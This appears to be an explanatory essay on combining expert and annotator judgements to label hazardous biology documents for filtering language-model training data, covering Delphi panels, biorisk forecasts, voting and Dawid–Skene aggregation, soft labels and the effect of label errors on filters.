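An expert who rates three documents 100, 200 and 300 gets the same Z scores as one who rates them 700, 800 and 900. That is fine for choosing the top 20 issues. But if the first expert means that all three documents are fairly harmless and the second that all three are dangerous, converting to Z scores removes the disagreement a developer most needs to know about.

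### How likely experts think an attack is

Researchers have also used the Delphi method to assess the threat itself. When Boddie, Watson and colleagues published *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* in 2015, an analysis of risky research was expected to consider whether publishing results might make weapons easier to develop. They argued that assessing the security risks required first working out how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security and how easily others could misuse legitimate research. They called this kind of assessment "fraught with uncertainty". A related Delphi study, *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, asked American specialists which principles and safeguards should govern laboratory research on biological threats for defence. Asking about threats and safeguards separately makes sense because two experts can support the same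 safeguard while disagreeing about the threat.

Language models have since made the question of likelihood more pressing. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They estimated the chance that human activity would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI models gained certain abilities:

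| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows use expert judgement to compare AI safeguards, but those safeguards did not include filtering training data. A developer could ask a panel the same kind of question about a filter, such as how much the risk would fall if no model had been trained on a certain category of document.

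A median doesn't show how far apart the experts were. The Forecasting Research Institute also published 95% confidence intervals, but these show only how much the median might change with a different sample of experts. In a later survey by the institute, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question. This one also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

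Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports a third kind of range. Six experts and five superforecasters estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic. Their median estimate was 0.1%, with a range from 0.01% to 1%. Each respondent also gave a low and a high estimate, and the ends of the range are the medians of those. The range therefore reflects how unsure a typical respondent was, not how much the 11 respondents differed.

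These ranges are easy to confuse, and only the first would reliably shrink if an organiser recruited more experts of the same kind. A developer who mistakes a narrow interval around a median for agreement could conclude that experts have settled a question on which their answers differ by a factor of 200.

Righetti also split the risk into six parts, including how many people could make a virus, how many would try, and how often an attack would start an epidemic. Two experts with very different overall estimates can then see which part they disagree about.

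### When new evidence and other people's forecasts arrive together

Parry and colleagues also asked their respondents to predict the result of an experiment in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents took the survey again, after seeing the result and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates became much narrower.

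The range of forecasts narrowed in the second round, which looks like success, but respondents saw the experiment's result and their peers' forecasts together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Some respondents surely had a good reason to change their forecasts, because the language models had helped the novices less than most people expected. The survey could have separated the two effects by showing one group only the result and another only the forecasts.

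Exchanging views doesn't always produce agreement. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes the results of a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute had participants share arguments and update their forecasts. The biorisk experts' median probability of human extinction from an engineered pathogen was 1%, while the superforecasters' was 0.01%, so an average of the two would represent almost nobody's opinion. The groups were much closer on catastrophes from engineered pathogens, at 3% and 0.8%.

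### Agreement and accuracy

Critics cited by Wintle and colleagues say the Delphi method confuses opinion with systematic prediction and gives people too much confidence in the result. The 2025 forecasts show how wrong a median can be. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

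In the experiment with novices, the people who knew most about the laboratory work made the worst predictions:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |

A panel of only virologists could have agreed closely on a figure several times too high. However, the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, and predicting how novices will do is a different task from reading a document. A virologist who overestimates novices may still be the only person on a panel who recognises a crucial detail.

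Some evidence supports structured methods. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) cite research in which these methods improved group judgement and outperformed prediction markets, and a review of a long-term Delphi study on health, which was right about 14 of 18 developments. But they acknowledge that the method is difficult to evaluate because people apply it so inconsistently. To be worth using, a Delphi panel also only has to do better than the meeting or lone expert it replaces.

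Researchers can test a panel's accuracy directly when it predicts events. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* compares estimates of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, made by 76 people in eight randomly chosen groups, with what actually happened. Hazard labels rarely get such a test, but a panel's accuracy on the judgements that can be checked would give a developer some idea of how far to trust the rest.

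A panel's summary can also hide a minority view that is correct. In the invented example, a report that gave only the first-round median would describe the note as nearly harmless and omit the sentence that E had found. An organiser can reduce this risk by circulating every reason in full and by letting any one expert keep a document under discussion, much as participants in the horizon scan could keep an issue from being dropped. These steps do not help a small committee without a dissenter, because it has no minority view to circulate.

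### Who is on the panel

The choice of participants can influence a panel's answer even when every round is fair. Kemp and colleagues repeated the 2017 horizon scan with 38 people from 13 countries, half of whom had not taken part the first time. Their list of 20 issues was substantially different from the first. They attribute this to the new participants, a broader definition of the field and changes in research, so the effect of the panel alone is unknown. Still, treating either list as what experts in general believe would be risky.

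The forum post *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* criticises how several panels were recruited. The organisers of the 2025 forecasting study invited about 1,500 experts, and only 46 completed it. Invitees were warned to expect 5 to 15 hours' work, so busy experts may have declined whatever they thought of the risk. But experts who already worried about AI and pandemics may have been more willing to take part. The post adds that the institute's earlier tournament recruited through organisations concerned with existential risk, which could partly explain the gap between its experts and superforecasters.

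A more recent Delphi study had a higher response rate but far fewer participants. Sabra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, looked for biosafety and biosecurity experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with advanced degrees or long experience, several publications and a good reputation among their peers. The forum post says that 13 of the 25 invitees took part. Participants also recommended others. This is a practical way to find specialists, but people tend to recommend colleagues they respect, who may share their views. The study left out specialists in the converging technologies it discussed because its focus was biosecurity.

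Adding more people from the same circle would not fix this. A developer could instead recruit two panels through different routes, such as biosecurity institutes and university virology departments, and give both the same 50 documents. If each panel agreed internally but the two gave different labels, the developer would know that the choice of panel affected the labels. It should also publish how many people it invited and how many accepted.

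### Panels for the rubric, not for every document

Nobody could run a Delphi panel on a whole training set. If five experts each rate a document twice, at 15 minutes per rating, the document takes 2.5 hours of expert time. A training set of a million documents would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 working years. Two hundred documents would take 500 hours, which is expensive but possible.

The usual proposal is that a panel should write the rubric and decide the labels for a small reference set, leaving most of the labelling to annotators and classifiers. The panel could start with 200 documents on which ordinary annotators disagreed, recording a label, the reasons for it and any dissent for each document. The reasons would show where the rubric needs another sentence, such as one that specifies the attacker's skills.

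The developer should show the panel only half of the 200 documents until it has revised the rubric. The panel would then label the other half, and annotators who had not seen those labels would apply the new rubric to the same documents. If the annotators still disagreed with the panel, either the rubric would need more work or the panel would be relying on something it had not written down.

Annotators could collect cases that the rubric doesn't cover and send them to the panel every few months, or sooner if a case looked serious. A version number on the rubric would let the developer find the labels that each revision affects.

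The developer should also test a second panel on part of the reference set, since everyone else would follow the first panel's rubric. The reference documents are unusually difficult, so a classifier's score on them would not show how it performs on ordinary text.

The panel also needs permission to leave some documents unresolved. If the organiser insists on an agreed label for every one of the 200, experts may give way on the last few just to finish, and annotators will then treat those labels as though the panel had been sure of them.

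## Turning conflicting labels into one training label

A filter has to keep or remove each document, even when a panel leaves it unresolved, and the classifier behind the filter needs training labels. The developer therefore needs an aggregation rule, which turns several annotators' labels into one label or score. Different rules can give very different results from the same votes. In the example below, one rule removes 1,596 documents and another removes 104.

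### Counting flags

Three annotators read the same 10,000 documents, of which 200 (2%) are hazardous. Each annotator catches 80% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. We assume for now that their mistakes are independent, so knowing which hazardous documents one annotator missed doesn't help predict which ones the others missed.

The simplest rules count flags. If a single flag is enough to remove a document, a hazard escapes only when all three annotators miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. A majority catches a hazard with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%, and all three catch it 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time. The same formulas with 5% in place of 80% give the false alarms:

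| Rule | Hazards caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 198 | 1,398 |
| Majority | 179 | 71 |
| Unanimity | 102 | 1 |

Requiring a second flag prevents 95% of the false alarms but misses another 19 hazards. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed hazard is compared with a false alarm.

### What a single flag is worth

The chance that a document is hazardous depends on how many of the hazardous and harmless documents get the same number of flags:

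| Flags | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents | Chance of hazard | Remove if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8,402 | 0.02% | 5,250 false alarms |
| 1 | 19 | 1,327 | 1.4% | 69 false alarms |
| 2 | 77 | 70 | 52% | 0.9 false alarms |
| 3 | 102 | 1 | 99% | 0.01 false alarms |

The last column comes from comparing expected costs. If *p* is the chance that a document is hazardous, keeping it costs *p* × (cost of a miss) on average, and removing it costs (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). Removal is cheaper when

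p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or 0.99%. A document with one flag has a 1.4% chance of being hazardous, so the developer should remove it. If a miss is only 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or 1.96%, and the developer should keep the document.

Before anyone reads a document, its chance of being hazardous is 2%, and one flag and two passes make that chance lower. If only 0.2% of documents were hazardous, the same three labels would mean a 0.14% chance, and a miss would have to be about 700 times as bad as a false alarm to justify removing the document. A developer who measures error rates on a sample rich in hazards therefore can't apply the resulting rule to ordinary web text without adjusting it for the lower base rate.

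The biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed passages that scored above 0.0105. If that score were the true probability that a passage is hazardous, the threshold would imply that a miss is about 94 times as bad as a false alarm. But about a third of the classifier's training examples were hazardous, a much larger share than in ordinary text, so its scores probably overstate that probability, and the actual ratio may have been higher.

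### When one annotator can remove a document

The any-flag rule gives every annotator a veto. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this can go wrong even if everyone is competent and means well. They imagine several people who can each take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them overestimates the value of a bad action:

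chance that somebody errs = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here *p* is one person's chance of making the mistake and *N* is the number of people. The same problem arises in reverse when anyone can block a good action, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. The any-flag rule gives each annotator the same power. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate, three annotators remove 14% of harmless documents, five remove 23% and ten remove 40%.

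A majority vote, by contrast, improves as the panel grows, if the annotators' mistakes are independent. A majority vote of five annotators would catch 188 hazards with only 11 false alarms. Bostrom and colleagues recommend majority voting as one way to avoid the curse, because it depends on the middle estimate instead of the most extreme one.

Their argument doesn't settle the matter for hazard labels, because the people in their model have already weighed the action's harms and benefits, and annotators should leave that weighing to the developer. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the any-flag rule is a sensible way to take that into account, and it beats majority voting in the example. Its expected errors are as bad as about 1,560 false alarms, compared with 2,150 for majority voting. If a miss is only as bad as 50 false alarms, majority voting does better, with a total of about 1,110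 compared with 1,480 for the any-flag rule.

The curse is a problem if annotators also try to be cautious. An annotator who flags every doubtful document because a miss would be terrible has already applied the developer's cost ratio, and the any-flag rule applies it again.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe a remedy that needs no vote. Each person can become more reluctant to act as the group grows, because her decision matters only when everyone else disagrees with her. This would work badly for annotators, since the meaning of a label would then depend on the size of the panel. The paper's slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" suits them better. An annotator can record what she believes and let the developer's rule determine what happens to the document.

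### Weighting annotators by reliability

So far, every vote has counted equally. Suppose a third annotator, C, is much better than A and B, catching 95% of hazards and wrongly flagging only 1% of harmless documents. A document that only C flags has a 7.9% chance of being hazardous, compared with 0.35% for one that only A flags. A developer who removes every document with more than a 1% chance of being hazardous should act on C's lone flag but not on A's.

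The difficulty is finding out which annotators are reliable when the correct labels are unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a method for medical records, where the patient's true response may be unavailable, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their model estimates each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement among annotators. For a yes/no label, each annotator has two error rates, one for missing hazards and one for flagging harmless documents.

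The calculation alternates between guessing the labels and guessing the error rates. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labelled for how engaged the viewer looks, sets out the steps, which work like this for hazard labels:

1. Make a first guess at each document's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates, along with the share of documents that are hazardous.
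3. Use these rates to recalculate the chance that each document is hazardous.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the hazard rate by the chance that each annotator would give the label she gave. For a document that only one of the original three annotators flagged:

hazardous: 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00064

harmless: 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0442

The chance of a hazard is again 0.00064 / (0.00064 + 0.0442), or 1.4%, but here the method estimates the 80% and the 5% instead of taking them as inputs.

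This can overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, two annotators choose one category, and a third, more accurate annotator chooses the other, which is four times as common. The model gives the majority's answer an 11% chance of being right.

The method can also use labels from an annotator who seems unreliable. Someone who catches 95% of hazards but wrongly flags 30% of harmless documents would be right only about 70% of the time. Her flags mean little, but a pass from her is stronger evidence of harmlessness than a pass from an ordinary annotator in the example, because she misses so few hazards. The model gives no weight to labels from anyone who flags hazardous and harmless documents at the same rate.

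Estimating each annotator's error rate separately for each category can make the combined label much more accurate. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators whose accuracy depended on the true category. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene, which estimates these separate rates, recovered the right label 88.1% of the time, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. Giving each annotator a single weight did no better than majority voting. Hazard annotators' error rates probably differ by category too, but the simulation did not vary whether annotators shared mistakes.

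The model assumes that each document has one true label, that each annotator's error rates are the same for all documents in a category, and that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true label is known. Two annotators are too few to fit it, because their answers form only four combinations of yes and no, and the model has five unknown rates. Three are just enough in principle, but how often each one catches hazards still has to be estimated from the few hazards in the sample.

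An extension called GLAD relaxes the assumption that all documents are equally hard. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula:

chance of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

In GLAD, an annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a document with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time if the easiness is 0.1. GLAD gives each document a single easiness value for all annotators, so it cannot represent a paper that is easy for a virologist and hard for a chemist.

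### When annotators miss the same documents

The assumption that annotators make errors independently is the one most likely to fail for hazard labels. If three annotators all imagine a novice reader, they will mark the same specialist papers as safe. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a milder version from a project that labelled names in text. Annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed on the wrong labels.

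Suppose 30 of the 200 hazards are specialist papers that all three annotators pass because of their shared threat model. Each annotator still catches 160 hazards, or 80%, but all of them are among the other 170:

| Rule | Caught if misses are independent | Caught with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 198 | 170 |
| Majority | 179 | 168 |
| Unanimity | 102 | 142 |

The any-flag rule now misses 30 hazards instead of about two. Adding seven annotators with the same threat model would catch none of the 30 and would raise false alarms from 1,398 to about 3,930. Adding one annotator with a different threat model who recognised half of the specialist papers would catch 15.

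The developer would not notice the blind spot from agreement figures. The blind spot raises Cohen's kappa between two annotators from 0.18 to 0.22 because they now miss more of the same documents, so the panel looks slightly more reliable although it catches fewer hazards.

Shared false alarms are just as misleading. If all three annotators wrongly flag the same 490 harmless documents, perhaps because each document contains an alarming description of an outbreak, a majority vote removes none of those mistakes. If the annotators' misses are still independent, a document with three flags then has only a 17% chance of being hazardous, compared with 99% if their false alarms were independent too.

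Dawid–Skene can make matters worse by treating a correct minority as unreliable. Suppose the 200 hazards are 100 beginner's guides and 100 specialist reviews. A and B imagine a novice and flag only the guides. C also considers trained workers and flags all 200. For simplicity, assume nobody makes any other mistakes.

The model starts with the majority vote, which labels the 100 guides hazardous and everything else harmless. By those labels, A and B made no mistakes, and C wrongly flagged 100 of 9,900 harmless documents. The model then calculates the probability that a specialist review is hazardous, given that A and B both passed it and are estimated never to miss a hazard. That probability is zero, so the labels do not change and the calculation stops. C was right about every document, but the model counts half of her flags as mistakes.

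More rounds or a better starting point would not necessarily help, because the mathematics works as intended but wrongly assumes that the annotators err independently. For C to be right, A and B must both have missed the same 100 of 200 hazards. Independent annotators would almost never do that, so under this assumption it is much more likely that C is too quick to flag.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that Dawid–Skene can give most of the weight to annotators who are expert in only one type of item, and then mislabel the other type. This could easily happen with a panel of biologists and chemists. Majority voting is worse when the model's assumptions hold but tends to be more robust when they do not. One precaution is to fit Dawid–Skene separately for each subject, although each fit would then have fewer hazards to learn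 from.

### Sending disputes to another expert

In adjudication, either a senior expert decides the label or the annotators discuss the document. A person can then examine why the annotators disagree, which no voting formula can do. Amazon's extra-rater rule, by contrast, only added another score to the average.

The developer has to decide which documents count as disputed. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* defines "manual tie breaking" as having a person inspect items with no majority label. Three annotators giving yes/no labels always produce a majority, so under that rule a senior expert would never see a document. She needs to see documents with two-to-one votes.

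In the original example, 1,493 documents have one or two flags. If a senior expert reads all of them, catches 95% of the hazards and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the final result is:

| Rule | Hazards caught | False alarms | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 198 | 1,398 | 0 |
| Majority | 179 | 71 | 0 |
| Senior expert decides split votes | 194 | 15 | 1,493 |

The senior expert makes nearly 1,500 readings, which adds only about 5% to the annotators' 30,000 but takes about 370 hours at 15 minutes each. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, adjudication lowers the expected harm of errors from the equivalent of about 1,560 false alarms under the any-flag rule to about 660. Adjudication is worthwhile only if that reduction justifies the expert's time.

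The calculation also assumes that the senior expert makes different mistakes from the annotators. If she trained them, they may miss the same hazards she does. Because she reads only disputed documents, she will never see a hazardous document that no annotator flagged. A developer should therefore include some unflagged documents among those she reviews, without telling her which they are.

Discussion takes less time when a single fact would settle the dispute. In the survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, two annotators labelled each task independently, discussed their differences and called in a third only if they still disagreed. The researchers dropped papers when even a third annotation could not settle how many labelling tasks the paper contained, which is partly why the final set included 41 of the 61 papers they had selected.

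A developer could likewise drop disputed documents from a classifier's training examples, but the classifier would still have to sort such documents when filtering, after learning only from clear ones.

### Averages and soft labels

Scores and probabilities give more information than a yes or no, but the developer still has to combine the annotators' answers. Suppose three experts put the chance that a document is hazardous at 0.1%, 0.1% and 10%. The average is 3.4% and the median is 0.1%, so a developer with a 1% threshold would remove the document if it used the average and keep it if it used the median. One worried expert can raise the average a lot, but the median here would be the same however worried she was. Saebo and colleagues used a mixed rule for code requests, taking the majority score where there was one and a rounded average otherwise.

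A soft label keeps the division of opinion instead of reducing it to yes or no. If one of three annotators flags a document, its soft label can be 1/3. A classifier then learns by minimising this loss, where *s* is the soft label and *q* is the classifier's estimate:

loss = −[s × log q + (1 − s) × log(1 − q)]

The loss is lowest when *q* equals *s*, so the classifier learns to output 33% for documents like this one, instead of the 0% it would learn from a majority label.

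Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when people legitimately disagree, classifiers should learn the distribution of their answers. They compared soft and majority labels on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is and what an image shows. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and made no significant difference on the other two. They also brought the classifiers' predictions closer to the annotators' votes. The paper reports an average improvement of 32% on this measure, but the figures in its results table average about 20%, and only the image task reached 32%.

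None of these tasks involved danger, and the argument is weaker when disagreement comes from mistakes. In the example of 10,000 documents, a document with one flag gets a soft label of 33%, but its chance of being hazardous is 1.4%. The soft labels add up to 650 hazardous documents instead of the true 200, because most flags are false alarms. If the annotators' mistakes are random, the probability from Dawid–Skene is a better soft label than the share of votes.

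*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to AI, describes soft labels as especially suitable when preferences are subjective. That applies to disagreements about how much risk to accept, but not to disagreements about whether a procedure works, which is a factual question. A classifier that learns "33% of experts think it works" has learned about the experts' opinions rather than about the procedure.

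A small number of votes also makes a soft label imprecise. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested an alternative on images, showing the classifier one person's vote at a time. An image with a 2–1 split would have one label in two rounds of training and the other in the third. With 5 to 50 votes per image, this method matched the full range of human opinion slightly better than soft labels did, though they repeated the comparison only five times. With all the votes, the two methods were equally good, and both produced much more realistic levels of confidence than majority labels. The researchers didn't test panels as small as three.

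Developers can also train a classifier to predict each annotator's labels separately. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, set up a model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. This keeps a consistent minority view visible, but each annotator has to label enough examples for the model to learn from, and hazard experts are scarce.

Neither approach reliably identifies which new documents experts would dispute. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, training on soft labels or individual annotators' labels changed which comments the models got right more than it changed their overall agreement with the annotators. Classifiers trained on soft labels were only slightly better than simple word statistics at ranking disputed comments above unanimous ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a score near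 50% means experts would disagree about a document.

### How much label errors weaken a filter

As with the State Department cables, scattered mistakes in training labels do less damage than consistent ones, which the classifier learns.

Mistakes in the filter's final decisions, however, don't average out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured their effect by trying to prevent language models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tested filtering individual tokens (words and parts of words) and filtering whole documents. On medical text, their largest model trained with token removal did only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

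Rathi and Radford then flipped some of the token classifier's decisions at random, so the filter kept some medical tokens and removed some harmless ones. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. By their formula, flipping 5% of its decisions would raise that to about 15%. Even small increases in this error rate made the filter much less effective, though the effect levelled off at higher rates.

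Lowering the removal threshold can compensate for a poor classifier. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, and a sufficiently large model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In the earlier formula, a larger model may make each false alarm less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold. But stricter filters also reduced performance on harmless text, and the developer has to pay for more computing power to use a larger model.

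They also tested whether a classifier can improve on the labels it learns from. A small model labelled the text, and a larger one trained on those labels. The larger model was better than the small one at classifying tokens, but consistently worse at classifying whole documents. The quality of the original labels therefore matters more to a developer who filters documents than to one who filters tokens. Classifiers that learned from labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at filtering tokens than those that learned from token labels, so experts would not have to mark every word to make token filtering possible.

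These experiments cover random error well but systematic error only in part. The small model surely made some mistakes consistently, and the larger one overcame some of them when it labelled tokens. But AI models produced all the labels, and they were labelling whether text was medical, which is closer to identifying a topic than judging a hazard. Rathi and Radford did not test what happens when every annotator overlooks the same category. Someone could test this by marking all text on one branch of medicine as harmless, training the classifier on those labels and checking whether the resulting language model learned that branch.

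### Matching the rule to the disagreement

No rule is best for every kind of disagreement:

| Why annotators disagree | What to do with their labels |
|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | Use majority voting or Dawid–Skene, with a threshold based on costs |
| One annotator knows a relevant fact | Send the document and her reason to adjudication |
| The rubric is unclear | Clarify it and label the document again |
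| Annotators imagine different attackers | Keep a separate label for each attacker |
| Annotators accept different amounts of risk | Combine their estimates of the risk, then apply the developer's threshold |

When a rubric is unclear, majority voting only finds its most popular interpretation. The result can be worse when annotators imagine different attackers, because two who imagine a novice can outvote one who correctly says that a paper would help a trained worker. The developer should remove the paper if it gives enough help to any attacker the project is meant to stop. This resembles the any-flag rule, but here the annotators are answering different questions, so a lone flag isn't a sign of error.

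For differences in risk tolerance, the developer needs annotators' estimates rather than their verdicts, because each verdict already includes the annotator's own limit.

Often the developer won't know the cause of a disagreement in advance, but a small check can help. If mistakes were independent in the example, only one or two of every 100 documents with a single flag would be hazardous. Suppose fresh experts read 100 of them, along with the first annotators' reasons, and find 20 hazards. That is far more than independent mistakes would produce, so the developer should find out what the annotators who flagged them noticed before letting a majority overrule them. The fresh experts should include people with different threat models, or they may dismiss the flags for the same reason the majority did.
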